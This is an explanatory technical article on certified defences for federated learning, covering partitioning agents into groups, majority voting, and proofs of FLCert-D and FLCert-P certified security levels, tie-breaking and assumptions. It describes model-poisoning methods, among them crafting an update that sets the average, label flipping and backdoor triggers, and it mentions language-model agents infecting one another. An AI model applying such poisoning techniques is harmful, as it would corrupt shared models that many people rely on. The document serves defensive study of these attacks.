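# Dividing agents into groups and voting: a defence that limits what malicious agents can change

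## Federated training, malicious agents and the idea of voting by group

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many participants hold, without gathering the data in one place. The participants can be phones, sensors or organisations. Papers usually call them clients, but here we call them agents, a broader term that also includes programs that learn by acting in an environment.

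McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated training in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They designed it for phones, whose photos and typed text make good training data but are often too private to upload. Each phone trains on its own data and sends a server only the resulting change to the model. They listed corrupted updates among the problems a working system would have to handle, but left them outside the scope of their paper. Much later research addresses this problem, because the server cannot see what an agent trained on and an attacker may control some of the agents.

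One defence divides the agents into groups, trains a separate model in each group and decides each answer by a vote among the models. An attacker who controls a few agents can then corrupt only a few models, which the others usually outvote. Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) proposed this defence for federated learning in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* and proved how many malicious agents it withstands.

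### One round of training

Training runs in rounds. First, the server sends the current model to all agents or to a random selection of them. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, written $w$. Next, each agent $i$ improves its copy of $w$ on its own data by stochastic gradient descent. It takes a small batch of examples, computes how to change the parameters to reduce the error on that batch, and moves them slightly in that direction. After several such moves, the agent has a new list $w_i$ and sends the server its update, the difference $g_i = w_i - w$. Finally, the server merges all the updates into one and adds the result to $w$. Cao, Jia and Gong used 1,000 agents to train a model to recognise handwritten digits, with 3,000 rounds and five local moves in each.

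The base aggregation rule is the rule the server uses to merge the updates. McMahan and colleagues used a weighted average, now known as FedAvg, which gives more weight to agents with more data. Whether averaging the parameters of neural networks works can depend on where the networks start. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-reading models that had started from different random parameters, the resulting model performed badly. When both had started from the same parameters, the averaged model had a much lower error over the full training set than either model alone. The server provides this common starting point by sending every agent the same $w$ at the start of a round.

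In federated reinforcement learning the agents have no labelled examples. They learn a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of an environment, and they learn it from rewards. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same three steps with a different middle one. The agent takes the current policy $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, acts in its own environment and records $B$ trajectories, each a sequence of states $s$ and actions $a$. It then computes an update that makes the actions in well-rewarded trajectories more probable. With the REINFORCE algorithm, for instance, the update is

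$$g_i = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j=1}^{B}\Big[\sum_{h}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{j,h}\mid s_{j,h})\Big]\,(R_j - b),$$

where $R_j$ is the total reward of trajectory $j$, with later rewards discounted, and $b$ is a constant. The server merges the updates and adds the result to $\theta$ as before. But the agents collect their next trajectories with the policy that the server has just sent them, so damage done in one round also affects the data of the next.

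### How one agent can control an average

A poisoning attack corrupts the training data or the updates so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker may take over existing agents or add fake ones. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *FLCert*, give the example of a powerful computer that simulates many smartphones. A malicious agent can falsify its data and then train as the protocol prescribes, or it can skip the training and send any update the attacker chooses. The second option includes the first, since the agent could directly send any update that training on false data would produce.

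Some attacks are meant to make the model worse on all inputs. Others target chosen inputs and leave general accuracy intact. For example, malicious agents can relabel cars with a certain stripe pattern as birds and enlarge their updates, so that the trained model classifies any car with those stripes as a bird.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues prove in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that a plain average gives no protection against even one such agent. If the attacker wants the average of $n$ updates to equal some vector $U$, the malicious agent sends $nU$ minus the sum of the other $n-1$ updates. The total is then $nU$, so the average is $U$. For example, if five honest agents each send 1 for some parameter and the attacker wants an average of −10, the sixth agent sends −65. The same method works for any weighted sum in which the malicious agent's weight is not zero. It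 requires knowledge of the other updates, which Blanchard and colleagues assume the attacker has, but an agent without that knowledge can still ruin the average by sending an extremely large update.

Malicious agents can also do harm with moderate values. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, divided the MNIST set of handwritten digits among 40 machines and made two of them (5%) malicious. These two replaced every label $y$ with $9-y$ and otherwise computed their updates correctly. The accuracy of a simple classifier fell from 88.0% to 76.8%.

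Rules that resist outliers do better:

- The coordinate-wise median takes, for each parameter separately, the middle one of the values that the agents sent.
- The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest. That share must be at least as large as the share of malicious agents, so the server needs an upper estimate of it.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks a single agent's update. With $m$ malicious agents, it adds up each update's squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours and takes the update with the smallest sum; the proof requires $2m+2<n$.

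Krum ignores distant updates because counting all distances would let two malicious agents control which update it selects. One could send a very remote vector to drag the centre of the updates away, and the other could place its update at the new centre and be certain of selection.

In the experiment of Yin and colleagues the median brought accuracy back to 87.2% and the trimmed mean to 86.9%.

### Why a bound on parameters does not fix the answer

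The proofs behind these rules concern parameters. For well-behaved losses (strongly convex ones, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum) Yin and colleagues bound the distance between the parameters that training reaches and the best possible ones. If each agent holds $s$ examples, the bound for the trimmed mean is of the order

$$\frac{m}{n\sqrt{s}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{ns}},$$

up to logarithmic factors, and they show that no algorithm can achieve a better order. For losses with many hills and valleys, the usual case with neural networks, their theorem is weaker: training passes through a point where the slope is small.

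A label, however, can flip after a very small change in parameters. For example, suppose a classifier with two parameters computes $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and answers "cat" if the result is positive and "dog" otherwise. With $w = (1, -1)$, the input $(0.50, 0.49)$ scores 0.01 and is labelled a cat. If $w_1$ changes to 0.97, the score becomes −0.005 and the label becomes "dog". The input $(0.9, 0.1)$ is still labelled a cat after the same change. A bound on the parameters is therefore not enough to guarantee the label of a given input. One would also have to know how close the input lies to the boundary between labels and how strongly the scores react to the parameters. The theorems provide neither, and an attacker can push the parameters in the direction that affects its chosen inputs.

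Cao, Jia and Gong make this objection to the robust rules, and add that earlier attacks had substantially lowered the accuracy of models trained with them. They write that it was unknown whether any of these rules guarantees even one label when one malicious agent is present. Later work has improved the rules and the attacks but left this question open. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, gave the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a popular variant that averages several updates, but their proof, too, bounds the error in estimating a mean. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) lists several recent attacks whose updates look statistically or geometrically plausible but still bias the merged result.

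### From parts of a data set to groups of agents

The idea of voting comes from work on ordinary classifiers, which are trained in one place without agents. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) wanted to protect such a classifier against an attacker who adds bad samples to the training set. They split the training set into $N$ separate parts, train one model on each part, and return the label that the most models predict (a plurality vote).

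A hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any sample into a number, determines which part a sample goes to. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after division by $N$. The result depends only on that sample, so inserting or deleting a sample changes one part and therefore at most one vote. An altered sample counts as a deletion plus an insertion, so it may change two. If the samples were assigned in order instead, a single insertion near the top would move every later sample to a different part and change all the models. Training must also be repeatable, or an untouched part could produce a different model the second time, so Levine and Feizi sort the samples and fix the random seed.

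On MNIST, at least half of the test images provably kept their correct label even with more than 500 images inserted into the training data. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small colour photographs, the same guarantee held for only nine inserted images. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) later strengthened these guarantees by using each part of the data to train several models. Further gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), both methods come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, if the conjecture holds and the models learn from as few samples as any learner could.

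All these guarantees hold only if the number of bad samples is limited, and a malicious agent in federated learning has no such limit. It controls its own data set, so it can falsify every example and invent enough new ones to put bad samples into every one of the $N$ parts. It can also send an update that no data set would produce. The server could not apply the hash anyway, because the samples never leave the agents.

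Cao, Jia and Gong therefore had the server assign whole agents to groups. Each group of $k$ agents trains its own model in the usual rounds, with any base aggregation rule, and the $N$ group models vote. A malicious agent can affect only the models of the groups it belongs to, however many examples it poisons. In their version the server draws the groups at random, so they overlap. Cao, Zhang and colleagues added a version with separate groups, closer to Levine and Feizi's method. The server assigns each agent to a group by hashing its user ID, which the agent cannot change after registration, so an attacker cannot move its agents between groups. The scheme has changed little since. Fang and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning, and *CARVY-FL* (2026) keeps the vote and the way of measuring its guarantee but takes the agents' data into account when forming groups.

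Suppose six agents form three groups of two, with agents 1 and 2 in the first, 3 and 4 in the second, and 5 and 6 in the third. Without an attack, all three group models label a certain photograph "cat". Now agent 6 turns malicious. Its group is captured, so the safe assumption is that the attacker controls the group's vote, even though agent 5 is honest. The third model now labels the photograph "dog". The other two models are unchanged because none of their agents changed, so "cat" wins by two votes to one. With a single averaged model, agent 6 could have controlled the label alone.

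For a second photograph, the clean vote is two for "cat" and one for "dog". A malicious agent in the group that votes "dog" can't change the result, but in either of the other groups it can switch that group's vote, and "dog" then wins two to one. Nobody knows in advance which group the malicious agent will be in, so the answer "cat" has no guarantee.

Two malicious agents also put the result for the first photograph at risk if they are in different groups. In the same group, they can do no more than one agent could, so the attacker does best by spreading them out. Yin and colleagues point to the same weakness in an earlier method, which put machines into small batches to protect the training itself and fails when every batch contains one malicious machine.

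### What a certificate covers

The certified security level of an input is the largest number of malicious agents that provably cannot change the answer to it. In symbols, let $F(C, x)$ be the answer that the vote gives to input $x$ after training with the clean set of agents $C$. The level is the largest $m$ for which

$$F(C', x) = F(C, x)$$

for every set $C'$ in which at most $m$ of the agents have become malicious, whichever ones they are and whatever they send. The first photograph has level 1 and the second level 0. The vote gap, the winner's votes minus the runner-up's, largely determines the level, with some care needed for ties.

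A wrong answer can also have a high level. If all three models had called the cat a fox, that mistake would have level 1 too. So certified accuracy at $m$ counts only the test inputs that the vote answers correctly and whose level is at least $m$. Suppose the three models classify ten test photographs. The vote is right on eight of them, unanimously on six and two to one on two. It is wrong on the other two, unanimously on one and two to one on the other. Certified accuracy is then 80% at $m=0$, which is the ordinary accuracy without an attack, 60% at $m=1$ and zero at $m=2$. By the argument of Blanchard and colleagues, a single model trained with FedAvg already has zero certified accuracy at $m=1$.

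Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy, on the same test inputs, under any attack with at most $m$ malicious agents. Actual accuracy will often be higher, because the proof assumes that the attacker fully controls any group with a malicious agent, while a group that uses the median or Krum may well resist one bad member. The certificate also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas testing a defence against known attacks leaves open whether a new attack would succeed.

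The certificate holds only under certain assumptions. The server must be honest, training in the untouched groups must be repeatable, and the attacker must not be able to choose or change its groups. The certificate also compares predictions from two training runs on the same input, so it does not cover an attacker who later alters that input. This matters for backdoors, attacks that plant a trigger pattern during training and later show it to the model. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the protection from this kind of vote extends to backdoors, assuming the trigger alone would not have fooled the cleanly trained models. The number of malicious agents must also stay within the certified level, which is hard to be sure of where one computer can pose as many phones.

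## Proof for separate groups: how many can be captured and how ties are broken

The version of the defence with separate groups, which assigns agents by hashing their user IDs, has the simplest proof. Cao and colleagues call it FLCert-D, with D for deterministic. The groups can use different base aggregation rules. Let $v_j$ be the number of group models that vote for answer $j$. FLCert-D returns the answer with the most votes, and if several answers tie for the most, it returns the one with the lowest index.

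In the clean vote, $y$ is the winner and $z$ is the runner-up. The proof shows how many agents must turn malicious before another answer can win.

### From malicious agents to lost votes

Suppose $m$ agents turn malicious. Each belongs to exactly one group, so they capture at most $m$ groups, and fewer if some share a group. Every other group contains the same agents as before and trains with the same random seed, so it produces the same model and casts the same vote. At most $m$ votes can therefore change, and the proof assumes the attacker can set those votes at will.

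The effect of capturing a group depends on how it voted when it was clean. If it voted for the winner, $y$, the attacker can move its vote to the runner-up, $z$, which shrinks the vote gap by 2 because $y$ loses a vote and $z$ gains one. *Run-Off Election* (2023), a paper on votes among classifiers trained on parts of a data set, points out that moving the vote to a third answer shrinks the gap by only 1. Switching a group from a third answer to $z$ also shrinks the gap by 1. Capturing a group that already voted for $z$ doesn't help an attacker who wants $z$ to win.

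In the worst case all $m$ captured groups had voted for $y$ and all switch to the same rival. If $v'$ stands for the votes after the attack, then for every rival $j$

$$v'_y \ge v_y - m, \qquad v'_j \le v_j + m.$$

The winner still beats $j$ if it has more votes, or if it has equally many and the lower index. Let $[j<y]$ be 1 if $j$ has the lower index and 0 if not. Then $y$ beats $j$ exactly when $v'_y \ge v'_j + [j<y]$, and in the worst case this becomes

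$$v_y - m \;\ge\; v_j + m + [j<y].$$

Solving for $m$, with the runner-up $z$ as the rival, gives the certified security level:

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{v_y - v_z - [z<y]}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Cao and colleagues ran one experiment with 15 groups, using data from 30 people's phones to train a model that recognises activities such as walking or standing. Suppose the 15 models split 9, 5 and 1 over three activities, so the vote gap is 4. If the winner has a lower index than the runner-up, the level is $\lfloor 4/2 \rfloor = 2$. Two captured groups can bring the vote to 7–7, but the winner still wins the tie. A third makes it 6–8. If the runner-up has the lower index, the level is $\lfloor 3/2 \rfloor = 1$. One captured group leaves the vote at 8–6, but a second makes it 7–7, and the runner-up wins the tie.

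This formula gives the highest level anyone can prove without knowing more about the training. At least $m^*+1$ groups always vote for $y$, and if that many of them switch to $z$, $y$ no longer wins. A defender could claim a higher level only by showing that some captured groups keep their vote, for instance because they merge updates with a median that withstands one bad member. Cao and colleagues leave the use of such knowledge about the base rule or the task to future work.

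The formula uses the votes of a clean run, which the server doesn't see during an attack. But if at most $m$ agents are malicious, the clean and attacked votes differ in at most $m$ groups, so the argument also works starting from the attacked votes. The server can therefore put the votes it sees into the formula. If the result is at least $m$, a clean system would have given the same answer. Levine and Feizi's theorem for parts of a data set has the same symmetry, because it depends only on the number of samples in which two training sets differ.

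### Which rival sets the limit

Cao and colleagues compare $y$ only with the runner-up, and so do Fang and colleagues in their proof for reinforcement learning. But the attacker can back any answer, so one also has to check that no answer other than the runner-up could overtake $y$ with fewer captured groups.

A rival with fewer votes than $z$ never could. It starts at least one vote behind $z$, and a favourable index is worth at most one vote. In symbols, if $v_j \le v_z - 1$, then

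$$v_j + [j<y] \;\le\; v_z \;\le\; v_z + [z<y],$$

so $j$ never gives a tighter limit than $z$. In the 9–5–1 vote, the answer with a single vote has 8 votes to make up, and $y$ withstands at least three malicious agents who back it.

When several answers tie for second place, the formula must use the one with the lowest index as the runner-up. Suppose 15 groups give 6 votes to answer 2, 4 each to answers 1 and 3, and 1 to answer 4. With answer 3 as the runner-up, the formula gives $\lfloor 2/2 \rfloor = 1$. This is too high, because a single captured group can move a vote from answer 2 to answer 1. Both then have 5 votes, and answer 1 wins the tie because its index is lower. With answer 1 as the runner-up, the formula correctly gives $\lfloor 1/2 \rfloor = 0$.

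Levine and Feizi build this into the formula by taking a maximum over all rivals:

$$m^* = \left\lfloor \frac{v_y - \max_{j \ne y}\,(v_j + [j<y])}{2} \right\rfloor .$$

Cao and colleagues, Fang and colleagues, and *CARVY-FL* use a single runner-up, breaking ties by lowest index, which gives the same result. Software that sorts the answers only by votes and takes the second could report a level one too high.

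### Tie rules

All these papers break ties in favour of the lowest index. Levine and Feizi state this rule when they define the vote for Deep Partition Aggregation. Fang and colleagues do not mention ties in their definition, but in their theorem the action with the smaller index wins a tie, and the proof in their appendix relies on this.

Levine and Feizi took the rule from their earlier work on attacks that alter a patch of an image, and they note that it can raise the certified level by up to one. This is because the original winner still wins some ties. In the 9–5–1 vote, if the winner is first in the order, a 7–7 tie is not enough for the attacker to change the result.

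However, the rule favours low-numbered answers, making them easier for an attacker to promote and harder to displace. In Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing that Fang and colleagues use as a test, action 0 is to do nothing and actions 1 to 3 each fire an engine. A tie between doing nothing and firing the main engine therefore leaves the engine off. Cao and colleagues observe that the proof works with any fixed order. A designer could put the safest answer first, or use a hash of the input to set the order so that no answer has the advantage on all inputs. The only change to the formula is that $[z<y]$ must mean that $z$ comes before $y$ in the chosen order.

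Breaking ties at random is fairer but makes the outcome uncertain. Cao and colleagues do this in their version with overlapping groups, whose guarantee already holds only with high probability, but not in FLCert-D, where it would invalidate the deterministic guarantee. If two captured groups turn a 9–5–1 vote into a 7–7 tie, a coin toss changes the answer half the time. If the clean vote is already tied, two clean runs can return different answers, so there is no fixed answer to protect. A weaker guarantee still holds, because no coin toss is needed while $y$ is strictly ahead. If the vote gap is at least 1, up to $\lfloor (v_y - v_z - 1)/2 \rfloor$ malicious agents cannot change the answer.

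The cautious option is to count every tie as a failure. It gives the same number, and that level is valid however the software breaks ties. However, the level is one too low whenever the gap is even and the winner would have won the tie.

| Tie rule | Level for 9–5–1, winner has lower index | Level for 9–5–1, runner-up has lower index | Clean vote of 7–7–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest index wins | 2 | 1 | Lower-indexed answer, level 0 |
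| Random choice | 1 | 1 | No fixed answer |
| Tie counts as failure | 1 | 1 | Failure |

The choice of tie-breaking rule matters only when the vote gap is even. With two possible answers and an odd number of groups, the gap is always odd, so ties never occur. In Fang and colleagues' Cart Pole test, for example, five groups vote on whether to push a cart left or right to keep a pole upright.

### Assumptions behind the certificate

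The claim that $m$ malicious agents can capture at most $m$ groups requires each agent to stay in one group. In FLCert-D, the permanent user ID ensures this. An agent that could change its ID might corrupt one group for the first half of the training and another for the second half, and so capture two groups. Letting agents choose a group once is less serious, since the formula already covers the worst possible placement, but it would let an attacker create that placement deliberately. If the hash function is public and agents can pick their own IDs, an attacker needs only about $N$ attempts on average to find an ID that leads to a given group.

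An agent must also be unable to move other agents between groups. The hash ensures this because each agent's group depends only on its own ID. Deep Partition Aggregation uses a hash for the same purpose with samples.

Hashing makes the groups uneven. If 1,000 random IDs fall into 500 groups, about 68 groups get no agent ($500 \times 0.998^{1000}$). Levine and Feizi measured the effect of unevenness in a variant of their method where the attacker can change labels but can't add or remove images, so it is safe to use equal parts. With MNIST split into 1,200 parts, the individual models classified an average of 80.8% of test images correctly with equal parts and 78.6% with hashed parts. The predictions for at least half of the test images provably withstood up to 485 changed labels with equal parts and 460 with hashed parts.

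*CARVY-FL* does not keep the groups strictly separate, because it forms them from updates that all agents send after one pass over their data. A malicious agent can falsify that first update and may change which honest agents are grouped together. The proof step "every other group contains the same agents as before" then fails, unless the groups were formed before any agent turned malicious. The paper addresses the effect of hostile placement only partly, through simulated attacks.

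**Training must be repeatable**, or more than $m$ votes could change. Cao and colleagues therefore fix the random seed used in training. In federated training, the seed has to determine which agents the server selects in each round and which examples each agent puts in a batch. Even with a fixed seed, the result can still differ if a phone loses its connection in one run but not the other. The proof permits either one seed for all groups or a separate seed for each. Cao and colleagues use one seed in their experiments, while Levine and Feizi give each part its own because the models then make less similar mistakes and the vote is more accurate.

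Published results that use a fixed seed could be due to a lucky choice of seed. Cao and colleagues repeated an experiment with 50 different pairs of seeds, one for the hash and one for the training, and found that certified accuracy varied little compared with its average. An individual input's answer or level may still have changed from one pair to the next.

Training is harder to repeat exactly in reinforcement learning, because chance also affects which actions an agent tries and how its environment responds. The proof by Fang and colleagues depends on untouched groups learning the same policy again, but they do not mention random seeds.

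**Groups must not influence each other.** They can safely share a starting model if the server fixes it before any agent contributes. Sharing a quantity computed from everyone's data, even one that looks trivial, can let one group affect another. Levine and Feizi found that the image-recognition code they adapted rescaled pixel values before training with constants computed from the whole training set, even when the model was meant to learn from a small part of it. One inserted image would have changed the constants and with them every model, so they computed separate constants for each part. In their variant for changed labels, all models share features learned from the whole set of unlabelled images, which is safe because the attacker cannot alter the images.

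**The server must be honest.** The vote protects only against malicious agents. The server assigns the groups, merges the updates, stores the $N$ models and counts the votes, so a dishonest server can return any answer. *CARVY-FL* explicitly assumes an honest server.

**The number of malicious agents must be limited**, where $m$ counts accounts, even if one person controls several. Unchangeable IDs do not stop someone from registering many times, so if registration is free, an attacker can add accounts until $m$ exceeds the certified level. The limit has to come from outside the vote, for example from an identity check or a charge for each account.

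The number of compromised agents may also grow during training. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes how language-model agents that make decisions together can infect one another through their messages, and notes that they give varying outputs to the same input. The survey concludes that the guarantees of classical fault-tolerance protocols do not apply to such groups, because these protocols assume deterministic behaviour and a fixed, known number of faulty participants. This conclusion is not about votes among trained models, but the same features would cause problems for FLCert-D. Infection across groups breaks their separation, and $m$ would have to include every agent compromised at any point in the training. Varying outputs would matter only in honest agents, which must give the same output to the same input, since the proof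 already allows malicious agents to send anything.

### No more than half the groups

The best case for the defender is a unanimous vote, $v_y = N$. All other answers then tie for second place, so the level is $\lfloor N/2 \rfloor$ if $y$ has the lowest index of all and $\lfloor (N-1)/2 \rfloor$ if it doesn't. With 500 groups, these levels are 250 and 249 malicious agents. No input has a certificate against more malicious agents than half the number of groups, however good the models are.

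As a share of all agents, the ceiling depends on the size of the groups. With groups of equal size, $N = n/k$, so $N/2$ malicious agents make up

$$\frac{N/2}{n} = \frac{1}{2k}$$

of the total. That is 25% for groups of two, 5% for groups of ten and 0.5% for groups of a hundred. Adding agents doesn't help unless the number of groups grows with them.

Smaller groups let the defence tolerate more malicious agents, but each model then learns from less data. Smaller groups also limit the choice of base aggregation rule. Cao and colleagues could not use Krum, the median or the trimmed mean in groups of two, because none of these rules can identify the bad update when there are only two.

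Most votes are not unanimous, which lowers the certified level. To tolerate 100 malicious agents with 500 groups, the winner must lead by at least 200 votes, or 201 if the runner-up has the lower index. If only two answers receive votes, a lead of 200 means 350 votes to 150, so 70% of the group models must agree.

Groups can be very small if the task is easy enough. Levine and Feizi tried the extreme case on images of the digits 1 and 7, again with an attacker who can change only labels. They first sorted the 13,007 unlabelled images into two clusters by similarity. Each of the 13,007 models then received a single labelled image, which was enough to decide which cluster was which digit. The vote was right on 95.5% of test images, and each of those answers provably withstood 5,952 changed labels, or 45.8% of the total, which is close to the ceiling of one half.

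Reinforcement learning with few agents is the opposite case. By default, Fang and colleagues divide 30 agents into five groups and make nine of them (30%) malicious. Five groups can certify at most two malicious agents, or 6.7%. Nine malicious agents can be spread across all five groups, so the theorem for discrete actions gives no guarantee in this setting. Good results there have to come from the base aggregation rules inside the groups, and Fang and colleagues report that their scheme remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

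*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a limit on how many poisoned samples any defence can tolerate. If even the best learner needs $s$ clean samples to answer an input correctly, the conjecture is that no defence can tolerate more poisoned samples than the size of the training set divided by $s$, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, once one sample in $s$ is poisoned, $s$ samples drawn at random contain one poisoned sample on average. The paper proves the conjecture for several simple tasks, such as telling apart classes whose samples scatter evenly around a centre.

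If the conjecture applied to agents instead of samples, with the smallest workable group size $k$ in place of $s$, the limit would be of the order $n/k$, and the vote reaches $n/(2k)$. This is only an analogy, since the conjecture is about samples.

### Worst-case and random placement

The proof puts every malicious agent in a different group, and every one of those groups among the supporters of $y$. If the hash scatters the agents at random, the attacker will usually do worse. A given group escapes all $m$ malicious agents with probability $(1-1/N)^m$, so the expected number of captured groups is

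$$N\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^m\right].$$

For 100 malicious agents and 500 groups, this gives about 91 captured groups instead of 100. This figure comes from simple arithmetic, not from the papers. The number of captured groups varies little between draws, with a standard deviation of just under 3.

Levine and Feizi made a similar comparison for changed labels. If a data set of 60,000 labelled images is split into separate sets of 50, one for each of 1,200 models, 200 changed labels can affect at most 16.7% of the models. If each model instead drew its 50 labels independently at random, the changed labels would affect 15.4% of the models on average. They concluded that assuming the worst placement of the changed labels makes little difference when the attacker makes few changes compared with the number of models.

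A bigger source of caution in the proof is its assumption that every captured group had voted for the winner. In that worst case, 100 malicious agents can shrink the gap by 200 votes, so a vote of 350 to 150 is just enough to certify against them if the winner has the lower index. With random placement, about 30% of the 91 captured groups had already voted for the rival, so capturing them cannot shrink the gap. The other 64 or so can shrink it by about 127 votes, which leaves the winner ahead by about 73.

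Assigning accounts to groups by a random hash also raises the number an attacker needs to capture half of 500 groups, from 250 if it can choose where they go to about 346 on average. A few hundred free registrations can therefore overturn even a unanimous answer.

Certifying the average case would allow higher reported levels, but it would not be safe against an attacker who takes over existing agents. If the user IDs and the hash function are public, that attacker can look at the groups first and then pick one agent from each of $m$ groups. Average-case certification could be reasonable for fake agents that register without knowing where the hash will put them. A server could make the attack harder by keeping the hash seed secret, but the guarantee would then hold only with some probability and depend on the secret, which FLCert-D's guarantee does not need.

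Certified accuracy is also conservative because it assumes the worst placement of malicious agents separately for every test input. The groups that support the right answer may differ from one photograph to the next. Levine and Feizi explicitly make the same assumption for samples, allowing the attacker to use its whole budget afresh on each test image. A real attacker has to choose one set of agents for the whole training. There may be no set of $m$ agents that changes all the uncertified answers at once, so even a perfectly informed attacker may be unable to reduce accuracy to the certified figure.

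## Proofs for overlapping groups and for other ways of counting votes

In the first version of the defence, from 2021, the server draws each group of $k$ agents at random, so one agent can belong to many groups. A malicious agent can therefore corrupt several models instead of one, but there are also more models to outvote the corrupted ones. The 2022 version of this method is called FLCert-P, where P stands for probabilistic.

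### The guarantee when every possible group votes

Suppose first that the server trains a model for every possible group of $k$ agents. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ of them. Let $p_j$ be the share of these models that vote for answer $j$, with $y$ the winner and $z$ the runner-up as before. If $m$ agents are malicious, a group escapes capture only if all its members come from the other $n-m$ agents, so the captured share is

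$$q(m) = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

In the worst case every captured group had voted for $y$ and switches to $z$. The winner's share falls by $q(m)$ and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so $y$ still wins if

$$p_y - p_z > 2\,q(m).$$

The certified security level is the largest $m$ for which this holds. The inequality is strict because FLCert-P breaks ties at random, so a tie has to count as a failure in the proof.

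For example, six agents form 15 pairs, and each agent is in five of them. One malicious agent therefore captures a third of the pairs, so the gap in vote shares must exceed two thirds. A vote of 13 to 2 is enough, but 12 to 3 is not. Any set of $m$ agents captures the same number of groups, so it doesn't matter which agents are malicious. But with separate groups, an attacker can capture more groups by spreading its agents across them.

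Overlap helps the defender because malicious agents often end up in the same group, where a second one gives the attacker no further advantage. With 100 malicious agents among 1,000, overlapping groups of two give $q = 0.190$, so the required gap is 0.380 of the votes. With 500 separate pairs it is 0.400, or 200 votes. If the vote is unanimous, the overlapping pairs tolerate up to 292 malicious agents, against about 250 for separate pairs. These figures are calculated from the two formulas, not taken from the papers. For larger groups, the largest share of malicious agents that a unanimous vote can tolerate approaches $0.69/k$ with overlap, compared with $0.5/k$ for separate groups, so overlap can raise it by at most about 39%.

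### Estimating the vote from a sample of groups

Training a model for every possible group is rarely feasible. In an example from Cao and colleagues, 100 agents in groups of ten would need $1.73 \times 10^{13}$ models. With 1,000 agents, even groups of two are too many, because there are 499,500 pairs and each agent would have to help train 999 models. The server therefore draws $N$ groups at random and trains models only for those. With $n$ agents and groups of size $k$, each agent belongs to $kN/n$ groups on average, which is five for 500 groups of ten drawn from 1,000 agents.

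If $v_y$ of the $N$ sampled models vote for $y$, the fraction $v_y/N$ is an estimate of $p_y$, but a lucky draw can make it too high. Cao and colleagues replace it with a cautious lower bound $\underline{p}$ from the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to bound an unknown proportion from a sample. The bound is the value of $p$ at which a result as good as $v_y$ or better would have probability exactly $\alpha$:

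$$\sum_{i=v_y}^{N}\binom{N}{i}p^i(1-p)^{N-i} = \alpha.$$

If the true share were any lower, the observed votes would be even less likely. The bound therefore exceeds the true share with probability at most $\alpha$. For a unanimous vote the equation reduces to $p^N = \alpha$, so $\underline{p} = \alpha^{1/N}$.

The upper bound for the runner-up is $1-\underline{p}$. This is safe because the runner-up can only get votes that the winner didn't, and it means that only one estimate can be wrong. The condition becomes $2\underline{p} - 1 > 2q(m)$. When $\underline{p}$ is one half or less, the method abstains, returning no answer. Abstentions can't count as correct in certified accuracy.

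The drawback is that the method counts every vote not cast for the winner as a vote for the runner-up. If the true shares are 45%, 30% and 25%, the winner has a clear lead but no majority, so the method will almost always abstain, however many groups the server trains. With 500 separate groups, the same shares would give a level of 37.

The same $N$ models answer all $T$ test inputs. Cao and colleagues divide the total allowed error probability $\alpha$ equally among the inputs, so each bound has an error probability of $\alpha/T$. They prove that the chance of any wrong level in the whole test set is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 inputs, a unanimous vote of 500 models gives $\underline{p} = 0.968$.

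The results reported by Cao and colleagues are consistent with these formulas. For 500 groups of ten drawn from 1,000 agents, the highest possible level is 60, and certified accuracy on MNIST fell to zero at 61 malicious agents. On data from 30 people's phones, where they trained all 435 pairs, the highest possible level is 8, and certified accuracy fell to zero at 9.

Sampling can weaken the guarantee by more than overlap strengthens it. The table compares three ways to pair up 1,000 agents. The last column assumes $\alpha = 0.001$ and 10,000 test inputs, and all the figures come from arithmetic.

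| | 500 separate pairs | All 499,500 pairs | 500 random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes needed to certify 100 malicious agents, with two possible answers | 70% | Just over 69% | About 80% |
| Highest level, for a unanimous vote | 249 or 250 | 292 | 270 |
| Models that each agent helps to train | 1 | 999 | 1 on average |

The random pairs do better than separate pairs only when the vote is nearly unanimous. Random subsets also did worse in work on poisoned samples. According to *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, a method that splits CIFAR-10 into separate parts certified more than 46% of test images against ten poisoned samples, while methods that draw random subsets certified less than 40%. The comparison is not exact, because these methods allow for somewhat different attacks.

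The paper also objects to the error probability itself. An online service has no fixed number of inputs, so it can't divide $\alpha$ among them in advance, and the chance of at least one wrong certificate grows as the service runs.

The theorem concerns the vote of all $\binom{n}{k}$ groups, but the server uses only the $N$ models it has trained, and the proofs do not address this difference. With 500 random pairs, about 8% of the agents belong to three or more groups, while 37% belong to none. An attacker who could see the groups and take over the 100 agents that belong to the most groups would capture about 250 of the 500 groups, compared with about 95 if it chose 100 agents at random. The groups would therefore have to stay hidden from the attacker, which FLCert-D does not require.

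### Why a small number of groups always abstains

The phone data show what happens when the sample is small. The test set has about 2,575 inputs, so with $\alpha = 0.001$ each one gets an error probability of about $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$. If the server trains 15 random groups and all 15 agree, the lower bound is

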